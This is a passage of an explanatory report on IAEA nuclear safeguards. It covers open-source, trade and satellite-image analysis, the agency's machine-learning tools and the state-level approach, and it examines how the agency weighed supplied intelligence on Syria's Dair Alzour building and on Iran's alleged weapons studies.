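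The analyst takes the result to the state evaluation group, which compares it with the state's declarations, inspection results and images. The group may ask the state about the laboratory or propose a visit. A single paper rarely proves anything, but it can help inspectors identify a location to visit. Kips, Stern and colleagues (2017), in *Open Source Information Analysis to Support IAEA Complementary Access Activities*, consider open sources vital for choosing locations for complementary access.

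The weak point is finding relevant papers. According to *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, a 2024 report by Parada, Martindale and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, analysts' searches of the scientific literature depend on particular words being present. A search for "enrichment" will miss a paper that only uses the term "selective photoionisation", so an analyst has to know the field well enough to try both.

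### Trade and procurement

Some of the open-source analysts specialise in trade. They study what nuclear-related goods a state buys and sells, what its industry can make and what technical help it has received from abroad. Ardhammar, Ayache and other IAEA staff explain in *Analyzing Information On Nuclear-Related Trade, Industrial Capabilities And Technical Assistance* (2021) that analysts compare this information with the state's declarations to test whether the declarations are complete.

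Purchases are hard to interpret because much of the equipment has ordinary uses. Food-packing factories and enrichment plants both need vacuum pumps, for example, and a customs record may give only a broad category of goods, a weight and a price. Analysts therefore ask whether the state's known industry explains the purchase. A large order of pumps raises little suspicion in a country that makes semiconductors, but more in one with no obvious use for them.

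Trade analysis also affects how the IAEA plans its inspections. Ardhammar and colleagues describe how the results help the agency estimate how long a state would need for each step towards weapons material. The agency uses these estimates in acquisition path analysis. If a state's own industry can already make centrifuge parts, the estimated time falls and the IAEA may inspect more often. A mistake in the trade data can therefore change the inspection schedule even if nobody has accused the state of anything.

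The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has developed software for this work with the agency, including The Big Table, a tool for analysing trade data. In 2022 the agency was planning to install the tool on the safeguards network and wanted the centre's help to monitor world trade in phosphates, which often contain some uranium.

### Machine-learning tools

IAEA staff have developed machine-learning tools mainly to sort documents and find changes in images. A prototype addition to OSIS predicts how relevant each new document is and ranks the queue accordingly. A second program assigns each document to a stage of the fuel cycle, such as enrichment or reprocessing.

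The usual way to find a change is to compare each pixel or object in one image with its counterpart in a later one. This produces many false alarms because snow, shadows and a different camera angle also alter the pixels. *Semantic Segmentation with Deep Learning for Safeguards Imagery* (Larson and Laffite, 2022) presents an IAEA system that first labels the parts of an image as building, road, water and so on. It can then compare the buildings with the state's declaration and flag those that do not match.

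Larson and Laffite trained their system on public sets of medium-resolution images from satellites that pass over the same place often. Most earlier models were trained on images of cities, and nuclear sites are harder because their buildings vary so much in size and type. At a resolution of 10 metres per pixel, a 20-metre shed is two pixels long, so the system will probably find new halls more reliably than new sheds. Larson and Laffite intended it for preliminary screening, after which an analyst would look at the flagged sites.

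The agency's public summaries of these tools describe their purpose, and sometimes their training data, but give no accuracy or error rates. *The IAEA's Innovative Approach to Address the Challenges in the Collection* (Schneeweiss, Stojadinovic and Baude, 2024) states that the new methods have improved the collection and review of information, but gives no figure. An outsider cannot tell from these sources how often the tools miss something.

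A hypothetical example shows why the error rate matters. Suppose that OSIS collects 5,000 items a day and 25 of them are relevant. A filter that catches 95% of the relevant items and wrongly passes 2% of the others will leave the analyst with 124 items to read, about 24 of them relevant. But the filter will also discard about one relevant item a day, or some 300 in a working year, and nobody will know which. A filter trained on past examples is also likely to do worst on a process or phrase that was not in those examples, and a state with something to hide might well use one.

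To test a tool properly, analysts would label a large sample of documents or images, including rare and difficult ones, keep it apart from the training data, and count both what the tool missed and what it wrongly flagged. Parada and colleagues note that nuclear examples are scarce and that labelling them takes expert time. In January 2025 the IAEA invited 30 outside experts to a workshop in Vienna. The agency's report on the workshop, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, recommends that the safeguards department build its own benchmarks for satellite image analysis, which suggests the department did not yet have adequate ones.

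The workshop report is also the best public guide to what was in use by 2025. It states that AI was already helping the agency identify and prioritise relevant open-source information and review footage from surveillance cameras, but that it could not replace analysts and inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions. There is no such clear statement about change detection in satellite images, which Schneeweiss and colleagues described in 2024 as under development, together with a tool that compares particles from environmental samples with a global database. It seems safest to treat document sorting as routine and automatic change detection as still experimental.

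Interest in large language models is more recent. They can summarise documents and answer questions about them, but they sometimes make up answers. Retrieval-augmented generation is a partial remedy. The program retrieves passages from a chosen library and bases its answer on them, so an analyst can check the source. Parada and colleagues think this could suit the open-source library. If the library contained a false document, however, the program might still repeat its claims and cite it correctly.

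In January 2026 the IAEA announced an initiative, "SGAi", to identify uses for AI and deploy it under internal rules. A companion project, "SGLake", is meant to put the department's scattered data on one secure platform. SGLake may matter more at first, because a program cannot compare an image with a declaration if the two are in systems that do not connect.

### Yearly output

The number of satellite images the IAEA acquires is the clearest measure of the analysts' work. Parada and colleagues compiled the figures from the agency's annual summaries.

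| Year | Images acquired |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 556 |
| 2018 | 936 |
| 2019 | 1,951 |
| 2020 | 1,264 |
| 2021 | 1,786 |
| 2022 | 1,795 |
| 2023 | 1,768 |

The annual total more than tripled between 2017 and 2023, but it hardly changed after 2021, although the number of satellites and images for sale kept growing. At 1,768 images a year, the agency acquires about 34 a week. That would be enough for a new image about every nine months of each of the roughly 1,380 facilities and other locations where it worked in 2024, but the agency does not spread them evenly, so it must go longer without new images of many sites and acquire them much more often for a few. After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, for example, it acquired 157 images of Japan in less than three months, according to Quevenco.

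These figures measure purchases, so they don't show how many reports the analysts wrote or how often a report changed what inspectors did. The newsletter comes to about 250 issues a year, and the associate analyst's duties include regular contributions to reports for the state evaluation groups, but neither fact gives the total number of reports. A count of the discrepancies that analysts found, and of those that inspectors later confirmed, would be a better measure of the work's value than the number of images.

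### Misreadings

Analysts can misread a genuine image. A satellite image shows roofs, and the same kind of roof can cover a workshop or a laboratory. An analyst who already suspects a site may also take every lorry there as confirmation. Analysts should describe such images as cautiously as the IAEA did in February 2026, when it reported activity at Iran's enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow but added that without access it could not confirm "the nature and the purpose" of it (CFJC Today, *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*).

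Review by a second person helps, as does training in structured methods, such as writing down the innocent explanations and looking for evidence that would tell them apart. Several governments train the state evaluation groups in these methods. Reviewers who share the author's suspicions may still miss what the author missed, so visiting the site is usually the best way to check an image.

### Planted and machine-made falsehoods

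A state can also try to mislead analysts. *Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation*, a paper for an IAEA safeguards symposium, warns that false material may turn up even in scientific literature. A state might plant papers that make its research look harmless, or a rival might plant papers that make it look sinister. A false paper is easy to produce, but disproving it can take an expert days.

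Images can also be falsified. Parada and colleagues recall that a Swedish state agency once edited aerial photographs to hide a government headquarters, covering the buildings with trees and fields. They expect that states could use AI to forge satellite images, either to hide their own activities or to incriminate someone else. The IAEA workshop report adds that generative AI makes disinformation possible on an unprecedented scale, in text, sound and video as well as pictures.

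The IAEA has some protection against forged images because it buys images directly from the companies that take them. A forger would have to alter a supplier's files or persuade analysts to trust an image from elsewhere. A second company's image of the same place, or a radar image from the same week, would probably expose the forgery. Documents are harder to cross-check because ten websites that repeat a claim may all have copied it from a single source. Software that looks for signs of manipulation can help, but forgers can test their work against similar software before they release it.

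### Uneven language coverage

The IAEA can read open-source material from some countries much better than from others. Its job notices for open-source analysts require excellent English and treat Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, the other official languages, as an advantage. They don't list Persian or Korean, the languages of Iran and North Korea, two of the agency's hardest cases. In 2022 the IAEA still said it needed to get better at collecting material in languages other than English. It relied partly on donated help, including British-supported centres that gathered information from East Asia and the Middle East.

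Machine translation has made foreign-language sources easier to use, but analysts handle sensitive questions on a network that isn't connected to the internet, so they can't paste text into an online service. Translation also doesn't help with a journal that OSIS has never collected.

Uneven coverage can distort comparisons between states, because analysts may have plenty of papers to ask about from a country whose scientists publish freely in English and none from a secretive one. *Improving Data Access and Credibility in Low-Information Environments* describes the extreme case of North Korea, where the state's control of information makes it hard to obtain material and to judge its accuracy. If analysts find nothing on a subject in such a country, they learn very little about whether the work exists.

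## How does the IAEA's state-level approach use information, and why did states object?

Analysts' findings from images and publications affect the inspectors' work mainly through the state-level approach, the IAEA's safeguards plan for a state as a whole. The plan sets out what the agency wants to be able to detect in that state, and which inspections and headquarters work it will use to detect it. A state evaluation group writes the plan and the Deputy Director General for Safeguards approves it. The agency consults the state about inspections, but the state never sees the plan.

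### From a checklist to a plan

From the late 1980s, inspectors followed the Safeguards Criteria, a checklist the secretariat had written for each type of facility. It set how often inspectors should visit and how much they should check, based on the type and amount of nuclear material on site. The aim was to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" (8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium), roughly enough for one bomb. Inspectors had to be able to detect such a loss within a month if the material was ready for use in a weapon, within three months if it was still in spent fuel, and within a year if it was something like natural uranium, which needs much more processing.

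The checklist was based on the assumption that any state might be able to turn diverted material into a weapon. A state with one research reactor and hardly any chemical industry therefore received the same checks on that reactor as a state with long experience of extracting plutonium. The checks were predictable, and any government could see that its neighbour was treated the same way. But the checklist listed activities without specifying what each one was meant to detect. According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), staff therefore concentrated on completing the activities. The checklist also applied only to places the state had declared.

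In a state-level approach, the IAEA identifies the ways a particular state could obtain material for a weapon, then chooses inspections and other measures to detect each one. It introduced the first such approach in Australia in 2001 and had approaches for 53 states by 2014. Governments argued about the general idea, which the agency calls the "state-level concept".

The agency's leaders also described the new system as "information-driven". Under it, IAEA evaluators considered all information relevant to safeguards, including information from open sources and third parties, and used it to plan the next inspections and draw the yearly conclusion.

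*A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today* (Mayhew, 2020) traces the phrase "information-driven" to the IAEA's standing advisory group on safeguards. The advisers had considered "risk-informed" but feared it would suggest subjective judgement. Some governments then took "information-driven" to mean that foreign intelligence would steer the inspectors, and the IAEA stopped using the phrase after 2011.

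### How the IAEA draws up a plan

The agency has the same three objectives in every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement: to detect any diversion of declared material, any undeclared production or processing at declared sites, and any undeclared material or activity elsewhere in the state. In 2024, the secretariat completed its current procedure for turning these objectives into a plan.

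Staff begin with acquisition path analysis. They list the technically plausible ways a state could acquire weapons material and break each one into steps. The analysis doesn't cover building a bomb, and staff are not supposed to judge whether the state wants one.

Next, they estimate how long the state would need to complete each path. Experts from 13 countries, including Russia and the United States, and from the European Commission helped the secretariat define a model secret plant. The model gives a standard time for processing a significant quantity and specifies the equipment, industry and knowledge a state would need to build one. The IAEA classes a path as near term if it would take two years or less, medium term if between two and five years, and long term if five years or more.

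The agency then gives each path a coverage goal, which determines how much effort goes into detecting it. Short paths get higher goals, especially if they involve separated plutonium, highly enriched uranium, or the processes that make them. For each step on a path, staff set a technical objective, such as "detect undeclared reprocessing", and a performance target for how well the agency must meet it. Together, the targets must achieve the path's coverage goal.

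The state evaluation group waits until then to choose the measures and decide how often to use them. It tries to serve several objectives with one visit, and considers how close facilities are to each other. Several levels of management and a departmental committee review the result, and the group turns it into an annual work plan.

### A worked example

Marenia, an invented state, has a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol. It has a plant that makes fuel from natural uranium, a large research reactor and a good engineering industry, but has declared no enrichment or reprocessing. Staff identify two paths. On the first, which resembles an example in the agency's 2014 document, Marenia would secretly irradiate uranium in the reactor to make plutonium. This would take 18 months, so the path is near term. On the second, it would extract uranium from phosphate rock and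 enrich it in a hidden centrifuge plant. This would take four years, so the path is medium term.

The IAEA's public report gives no numbers for coverage goals, so this example assumes a goal of a 90% chance of detecting the near-term path and a 50% chance of detecting the medium-term one. The old checklist used the same two figures for high and medium detection probabilities. The times and targets in the table are also invented.

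| Path | Step | Months | Target | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | Divert uranium from the fuel plant | 1 | 50% | Inspections, material accounts |
| 18 months | Shape it into reactor targets in a hidden workshop | 3 | 20% | Open sources, complementary access |
| 18 months | Irradiate the targets in the research reactor | 10 | 70% | Inspections, cameras |
| 18 months | Extract the plutonium in a hidden laboratory | 4 | 20% | Open sources, environmental samples |
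| Four years | Extract uranium from phosphate rock | 12 | 20% | Satellite images, trade data |
| Four years | Convert it to gas in a hidden plant | 6 | 20% | Satellite images, trade data |
| Four years | Build and run a hidden centrifuge plant | 30 | 25% | Trade data, publications, images, complementary access |

The plan meets both goals if the chances of detecting each step are independent. The agency would miss all four steps of the 18-month path with a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 10%, so it would detect at least one step about 90% of the time. For the four-year path, the chance of missing every step is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 48%, so the chance of detecting at least one is 52%.

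Open-source and imagery work affects the plan first by changing estimates of how long each path would take. Suppose an analyst finds a paper showing that Marenian engineers have already run a small group of centrifuges. Staff might cut the estimate for the second path from four years to 20 months, which would make the path near term and raise its goal to 90%. The target for each of its three steps would then have to rise to about 54%.

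Analysts also help meet the targets for hidden steps, because inspectors can't routinely visit undeclared workshops. For these steps, the agency relies on complementary access and on collecting and analyzing information at headquarters. It also reassesses what the state could do in enrichment, reactors and reprocessing, as often as the performance targets require.

By the same arithmetic, inspections and desk work can replace each other. If the IAEA cut its checks on the research reactor so that the chance of detecting misuse there fell from 70% to 35%, the chance of detecting the 18-month path would fall from 90% to 79%. To make up the difference, the agency would have to raise its chance of finding each of the two hidden sites from 20% to about 45%.

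These percentages can make a plan look more exact than it is, because some are more trustworthy than others. A statistician can use the number of items inspectors check to calculate the chance that they will notice missing fuel, but has no comparable way to calculate the chance that an analyst will find an unknown laboratory, since nobody knows how many the agency has missed. The steps are also unlikely to be independent, because a state that hides its workshop well will probably hide its laboratory well too.

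Without an additional protocol, Marenia would not have to grant complementary access, and more would depend on headquarters. For states with very little nuclear material, the agency uses some unlikely sources, such as its own directory of radiotherapy centres. It compares the directory with the states' reports because treatment machines may contain depleted uranium shielding.

### Inspection numbers under the 2024 procedure

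The secretariat began revising its procedure in 2019 to make path analyses and plans more consistent across states. For now, the revised procedure covers only states that have an additional protocol and for which the IAEA has drawn the broader conclusion that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. The agency had applied it to 30 states by the end of 2023 and to 45 by June 2025, or 60% of the 75 states that received the broader conclusion for 2024.

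Many more states have a plan of some kind. Mayhew counts 131 such states at the end of 2019. Together they held 97% of the safeguarded material in states with comprehensive agreements.

The IAEA reports that the revised procedure has had "a very limited impact" on the total number of activities in the field. The expected yearly average stayed the same or fell for almost all the states and rose slightly for a few. The agency gives no figures, and its averages come from the plans, not from counts of actual visits. The safeguards department also had to stay within its existing resources, which ruled out a large increase. It is therefore hard to tell whether inspection numbers stayed flat because the path analysis justified it or because the budget required it.

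The secretariat is still adapting the procedure for states that lack the broader conclusion or an additional protocol. Those states will be a harder test of the procedure because the IAEA has either unanswered questions about them or less access to them.

### The legal case for using all available information

Because a comprehensive safeguards agreement covers all of a state's peaceful nuclear material, the IAEA has the right and the duty to check that the state has declared all of it. This duty would make little sense if staff had to ignore outside sources. In February 1992, the Board of Governors affirmed that the agreements also cover undeclared material. In 1995, it decided that the safeguards system should verify the correctness and completeness of declarations.

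Article VIII of the IAEA Statute says member states should give the agency any information they judge would be helpful, but it doesn't settle how much weight the agency should give that information. Mayhew concludes that the agency has never faced a legal barrier to using third-party or open-source information.

The General Conference, where every IAEA member has a seat, has also encouraged the practice. In 2001 it welcomed safeguards conclusions that drew on "all other information available to the Agency". In 2005 it invited states to report exports they had refused and suspicious attempts to buy nuclear equipment. By 2014 the agency was receiving about 150 reports a year of purchase enquiries that suppliers had turned down.

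Valery Bytchkov, a safeguards specialist whom Mayhew interviewed, points to a gap in the agreements. The first part sets out principles that cover the whole state, but the drafters took the procedures in the second part from older agreements that covered only particular facilities. In his view, this is why the IAEA needed the additional protocol. He agrees that the first part supports the state-level concept, so his point is about the agency's means of carrying out its duty.

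The IAEA has a strong case for using all available information, but doing so gives it fewer powers than a suspicious government might fear. Staff can use a foreign tip or a satellite image to question a state or to choose among the places they already have a right to visit. They need an additional protocol, a special inspection or the state's permission to enter anywhere else.

### The dispute of 2012 to 2014

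The IAEA had been writing state-level plans for about a decade before governments seriously challenged them. The Board took note of the original framework in March 2002 with little trouble. Mayhew, who interviewed former officials and diplomats, thinks a combination of factors caused the later dispute.

In November 2010 Herman Nackaerts, then head of the safeguards department, told a symposium that the agency's methods were still "very much prescriptive and criteria driven" and needed further development. He probably meant to publicise work already under way, but many governments thought he was announcing something new. In June 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance, based largely on American intelligence. A year later the secretariat's annual safeguards report described "state-specific factors" and state evaluation groups in detail, although the Board had not discussed these internal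 procedures. Earlier reports had mentioned parts of the system, but diplomats had missed these mentions because many missions in Vienna are small and change staff often.

At the Board's meeting in June 2012, some members questioned how the concept differed from "integrated safeguards", the agency's name for its combined use of a safeguards agreement and an additional protocol. That year, Russia's delegation accused the secretariat of making decisions on safeguards "behind closed doors". In September, the General Conference asked the Director General for a report.

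The Director General delivered the first document, GOV/2013/38, in August 2013, and Mayhew calls the reaction "vitriolic". The secretariat made matters worse at the Board meeting, where one senior official said that the state-level concept differed from integrated safeguards and another said they were the same. Some governments also believed that the secretariat had consulted other governments but not them. The General Conference noted that the Director General would produce a second document, this time "for consideration and action" by the Board.

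Tero Varjoranta, who took over the safeguards department in October 2013, spent most of the following year talking to member states. The secretariat invited written questions from all of them and held six technical meetings between January and July 2014. It answered the questions in GOV/2014/41, the supplementary document of about 60 pages issued in August 2014. Mayhew reports that even some of the loudest critics received the document well. The consultation was probably a large part of the reason, since the secretariat mostly explained its method rather than changing it.

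### How far the secretariat answered the objections

Some states without an additional protocol suspected that the IAEA would use the state-level concept as a "back door" to the protocol's extra powers. The secretariat promised that it would use those powers only where a protocol was in force and that no state would have to give it any additional information. This answers the objection well, because a government would know at once if inspectors asked for access that the state had never agreed to, and could refuse.

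The objection that the approach could discriminate between states is harder to answer. The IAEA's Statute bases the agency on "the sovereign equality of all its members", yet under the state-level concept two states with identical reactors can receive different numbers of inspections. The secretariat replied that it would follow the same procedure for every state with the same type of agreement, and that it did not intend to shift inspections from one group of states to another. It could also cite the agreements, which call for it to concentrate on material close to weapons use and to consider the state's whole fuel cycle when it plans inspections.

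This is a sound legal answer, since the agreements call for common rules and have never guaranteed equal numbers of visits. But governments can't easily confirm that the agency follows those rules. Under the old checklist, a state could compare its inspections with its neighbour's, but it can't compare state-level plans because it sees neither its own nor anyone else's. Integrated safeguards also reduce routine inspections for many states, but only for those that have accepted an additional protocol and received the broader conclusion. A government that regards the protocol as voluntary may feel penalised for refusing it.

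Critics also feared that staff would let political opinions influence their judgement of a state. In response, the secretariat limited itself to six state-specific factors and promised to add no others:

- the state's type of agreement and the latest safeguards conclusion
- its fuel cycle and technical capabilities
- the technical capabilities of its national system for accounting for nuclear material
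- whether the agency can use particular measures there, such as remote cameras
- the state's cooperation with the agency
- the agency's experience of working in the state

Most of these factors are matters of record. Cooperation is the most open to suspicion. Staff can count prompt reports, visas for inspectors and access to sites, but they have to judge how responsive the state is to questions. The secretariat's decision in 2019 to make its plans more consistent suggests that judgements had varied more than they should have. The standard times it has since introduced answer this objection better than anything it promised in 2014, though someone still has to decide whether a state's factories could make a working centrifuge.

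The argument about third-party information was partly about its quantity. The IAEA stressed that such information was a small share of what it received, which includes about 700,000 entries a year from nuclear material accounts. That is true but not very relevant, because one document can matter more than years of accounts. The secretariat gave more relevant assurances when it promised to check all such information, raise any concern with the state first and keep the Board informed. It also disclosed that it had found some third-party information "lacking in credibility".

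Mayhew regards the fear of intelligence-driven conclusions as a misperception. This seems a little too generous to the secretariat. Staff check third-party information in private, and the 2014 document doesn't reveal how much of it they had rejected or why. The promises will do little to reassure a government that doesn't already trust the secretariat.

The remaining objection was that the Board had never approved the concept. According to the secretariat, when the Board approves a safeguards agreement it authorises the Director General to implement it, so it doesn't need to approve each new working method. The Board had also taken note of the 2002 framework and the 2013 report, which Mayhew says normally amounts to approval at the IAEA. But the critics had asked for "action", and the 2014 document recommended only that the Board take note again. The secretariat may well be right on the law,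 but a promise about how it will use the concept can't satisfy a state that thinks the Board should have decided whether to adopt it.

### Positions in 2026

Russia still holds this view. In its statement of 5 May 2026 to the NPT Review Conference, the Russian Federation (2026) called on the IAEA's leadership to submit a comprehensive report on the concept for the Board's decision. Until then, it said, state-level approaches were "merely an experiment conducted by the Secretariat and interested States". By 2019, however, the system already covered 131 states. Russian experts had helped to develop the standard times for path analysis, so Russia seems to object mainly to the secretariat's authority and sources, and less to the technique.

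Russia also demanded that the IAEA draw conclusions only from information whose credibility the secretariat will defend "in an open debate" before the agency's governing bodies. The principle is fair, since a state can't properly answer evidence it isn't allowed to see. But a strict rule would force governments to choose between exposing their intelligence sources and saying nothing, and their silence would benefit a state with something to hide. The rule would restrict the use of commercial satellite images and scientific papers much less.

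The General Conference has been more supportive. Its yearly safeguards resolution in 2024 again welcomed the clarifications in the 2014 document. To avoid a repeat of 2012, the secretariat has explained the revised procedure to 25 members of the Board and other interested states and asked for their comments.

The Review Conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document. The blog post *International Safeguards at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) attributes this largely to a dispute between the United States and Iran over whether the text should name Iran. The draft passages it reproduces on the IAEA, compliance and the additional protocol don't mention the state-level concept. But the first draft would have had states bring the IAEA their concerns about another state's compliance "together with supporting information", which would have given third-party information some political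 backing. Those words were still in the second revision but not in the last two.

The first draft also called a comprehensive agreement with an additional protocol "the enhanced verification standard" for states that have both. Negotiators removed this too, and later drafts only encouraged states without a protocol to accept one.

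## How has the IAEA tested intelligence supplied by other states?

The IAEA has published enough about its investigations in Syria and Iran to show which evidence other governments supplied and which its own staff gathered. The dispute in Syria was mainly about one building, while the one in Iran began with a set of documents and grew to include four undeclared locations and some missing uranium.

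### The building at Dair Alzour

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a large building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2010), the agency first received information in April 2008 that the building had been a nuclear reactor. The agency did not say who supplied the information, but the United States published its case, with photographs, the same month.

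The reactor was allegedly not yet running and contained no nuclear material. North Korea had supposedly helped build it, and it was the same type as the North Korean reactor at Yongbyon, gas-cooled and graphite-moderated. Such reactors can run on natural uranium and are well suited to making plutonium. The information also linked three other places in Syria to the site.

Syria replied that the building had been a military site used for missiles. Syria had cleared and levelled the site by the end of October 2007, and it let inspectors visit only once, in June 2008. The IAEA reported its findings in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011).

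| Question | Supplied by governments | Gathered by the IAEA | IAEA's assessment in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and shape | Photograph of the bombed building | Commercial images from 2001 to 2007 | Comparable to the Yongbyon reactor |
| Interior | Images from two states, photographs of a reactor vessel | One radar image | Had the main features of a reactor |
| Cooling | None mentioned | Satellite images, inspectors' observations | Enough for 25 megawatts of heat |
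| Nuclear material | None mentioned | Particles of processed natural uranium | Indicated a connection to nuclear activities |
| Three related places | Alleged connection | No access | None |

The bombing had opened up the building, so the two governments' pictures showed a central hall, a cylindrical radiation shield and what looked like a pond for spent fuel. The IAEA had no commercial photograph from those weeks, so it bought a radar image, which matched the governments' pictures as far as its resolution allowed. The agency also used the published photographs of the reactor vessel to estimate that the core had 843 fuel channels.

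The evidence about water came largely from the inspectors' visit. Syria said the pumps on the river supplied a civilian treatment works about five kilometres away. The IAEA found that before the bombing, pipes ran from the pumps to the building and back to the river, and the pumps were not connected to the works. Afterwards Syria removed part of the return pipe and laid a new pipe to the works. A reactor that produces 25 megawatts of heat needs about 600 litres of water a second if the water warms by 10°C. The pumps could cool a reactor of that size, and a missile building would not have needed them.

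Syria said the uranium particles had come from the Israeli missiles. The IAEA thought this unlikely because of the particles' form and the way they were spread over the site. The samples also contained graphite, but the grains were too small for the laboratory to tell whether the graphite was pure enough for a reactor.

In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. It said it could never have absolute proof of a state's compliance and had to draw reasonable inferences from all the available information. On 9 June the Board found Syria in non-compliance and referred it to the Security Council, as Nuclear Engineering International reported.

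Taken alone, the agency's own evidence shows a large undeclared building with a cooling supply suited to a reactor, unexplained uranium on the ground, and a government that gave a false account of the pumps. That would have justified demanding answers, but identifying the building as a reactor depends heavily on pictures of the interior, which came from governments that had already concluded that it was one. The radar image gives those pictures only a little independent support.

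The IAEA was more cautious about the three related places. It had the same kind of allegation about them but no access, and declined to assess them. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities agreed to let inspectors return to places connected with the case. In September 2025 the agency reported particles of processed natural uranium in samples from one of the three. The finding makes the alleged connection more plausible, though the particles can't show what stood at Dair Alzour.

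Syria could also have settled the matter by cooperating, as it did over a small research reactor near Damascus. Inspectors had found unexpected uranium particles there in 2008 and 2009, and Syria's first explanations did not fit the samples. Syria then said staff had used material from a plant at Homs to prepare tens of grams of a uranium compound without reporting it. It let inspectors take samples at the plant. The results were consistent with the new explanation, and the agency returned the reactor issue to routine safeguards.

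### The cost of late sharing

In its 2011 report the IAEA regretted that it had not received the information on Dair Alzour in time, and that Israel had used force before the agency could establish the facts. If the agency had known of the suspicion in summer 2007, it could have asked to see an intact building. Syria might well have refused, but a refusal would also have been informative. By June 2008 inspectors could only take samples from cleared ground and look at the pumps.

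The information probably came late because a government that plans to bomb a site has reason to hide its interest in it, and a request from the IAEA would have warned Syria. The agency has no power to make a state share what it knows.

### The documents on Iran's alleged weapons studies

The documents that the IAEA learned of in 2005 filled more than a thousand pages and included letters, reports, presentations, engineering drawings and videos. According to these documents, Iranian engineers had studied how to make "green salt", a uranium compound used in preparing uranium for enrichment, tested high explosives, and redesigned the nose of the Shahab 3 missile to hold a new spherical payload.

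Early in 2008 the agency showed Iran some of the material, and Iran answered with a 117-page assessment. Iran accepted some of the names of people, places and organisations but called the documents forged. It pointed to faults in their form and format, and said that anyone could have manipulated electronic files. It dismissed the material on the missile's firing system as "an animation game".

An annex to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011) gives the agency's fullest account of how it tested the documents. Staff met several times with the government that supplied them and questioned it about its forensic work and underlying sources. They also checked whether the documents agreed with one another. The IAEA found that reports on the missile project, supposedly produced by six engineering groups, were consistent internally and with other information. The dimensions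 of the explosive components described in other material matched the space in the redesigned payload chamber.

More than ten governments gave the IAEA further information, such as records of purchases, travel and payments. The agency itself read Iranian scientific papers on neutrons and explosives, and in 2007 it interviewed a member of the secret supply network that had sold Iran enrichment technology. He said the network had also given Iran information on the design of a nuclear explosive.

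The agency also traced a foreign expert who, according to one government, had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons programme. It established in three separate ways, including from the expert himself, that he had been in Iran from about 1996 to 2002, ostensibly to help make tiny diamonds with explosives. This proved his presence and knowledge, but the connection to a weapon still depended on other evidence.

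To assess the missile payload, the IAEA consulted experts from countries that had not supplied the documents. They considered whether the payload could have been a chemical or biological weapon, ordinary explosive, a satellite or something else. The design had several detonators and was meant to explode in the air, but it had no way to release anything from the chamber. One sketch showed a test shaft 400 metres deep. The agency concluded that only a nuclear payload fitted this evidence. Iran agreed at a meeting in May 2008 that the information would amount to a nuclear weapons programme if it were true, so the dispute was about whether the documents were genuine.

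The military complex at Parchin shows how much the agency depended on precise information. In the early 2000s, a government told it that Iran was testing explosives there. Iran allowed two visits in 2005, and the IAEA used satellite images to choose which areas to visit. None of those areas contained the building now thought to have held a large steel explosives chamber, so inspectors found nothing relevant. When later information identified the building, the agency obtained commercial images that were consistent with that information, including an earth bank next to the building. A publication by the foreign expert helped confirm the chamber's dimensions.

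### How strong was the 2011 assessment?

The IAEA judged the information to be "overall, credible". It concluded that Iran had done work relevant to a nuclear explosive, under a structured programme until the end of 2003, and that some of the work might be continuing. It was less sure about the years after 2003 because it had less information about them.

The agency answered the charge of forgery by arguing that the documents were too numerous, detailed and complex for this to be likely. This is a good argument against the whole collection being invented, but a weaker one against a few false papers being mixed with genuine ones, since a skilled forger would use real names and projects. Iran's acceptance of some names is therefore weaker evidence that the documents are genuine than it might seem.

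The number of suppliers has a similar weakness. The IAEA described its sources as independent, but governments exchange intelligence, and two governments may have got the same claim from one informant. The agency questioned the main supplier about its sources, so it may have been able to rule this out in some cases, but the annex doesn't show how. For some claims, such as the manufacture of small capsules for a device to start the chain reaction, the annex cites only what one or two unnamed governments had said.

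Hardly any physical evidence supported the assessment. In 2008 the agency had reported that it had detected no use of nuclear material connected to the alleged studies. The images of Parchin showed a building and an earth bank, which fit many military activities. The IAEA needed the supplied documents to describe a project to build a warhead. Without them, it could have said only that Iran had bought some suspicious equipment, hosted a suspicious expert and hidden parts of its enrichment programme.

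The IAEA (2015) repeated in its final assessment of the issue that it had found the information credible. The Board closed its consideration of the issue that December, after Iran and six powers reached their nuclear deal.

### The archive and the sites it helped to identify

In January 2018 Israeli agents removed a large archive on Iran's earlier weapons work from a warehouse in Tehran. The IAEA now has the whole archive, according to *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025). Albright heads the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that is very critical of Iran. If the agency has everything Israel took, Israel can't be showing it only the most damaging pages, but the agency still can't tell what the agents left behind.

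The IAEA could test the archive better than the earlier documents because it described particular places where nuclear material should have left traces. Its papers mention a pilot uranium conversion plant, called the "Tehran site", about 75 kilometres south-east of the capital. The Institute for Science and International Security matched the plant to a group of buildings in a commercial satellite image from September 2003. It appears to be the site the IAEA calls Varamin.

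Iran demolished most of the buildings in 2004. Inspectors took samples there in August 2020, after months of Iranian resistance, and found particles of processed uranium of the kind a conversion plant would leave. A forger could have copied the buildings from an old satellite image, but could hardly have known that inspectors would find uranium there 16 years after the demolition. Unless somebody planted the particles, they are strong evidence that this part of the archive is genuine.

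### Images and samples at Turquzabad

In a separate disclosure in 2018, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told the United Nations that Iran was hiding a nuclear warehouse at a carpet-cleaning plant in Turquzabad, a district of Tehran with warehouses and scrapyards (Fortune, 2025). Iran denied the claim.

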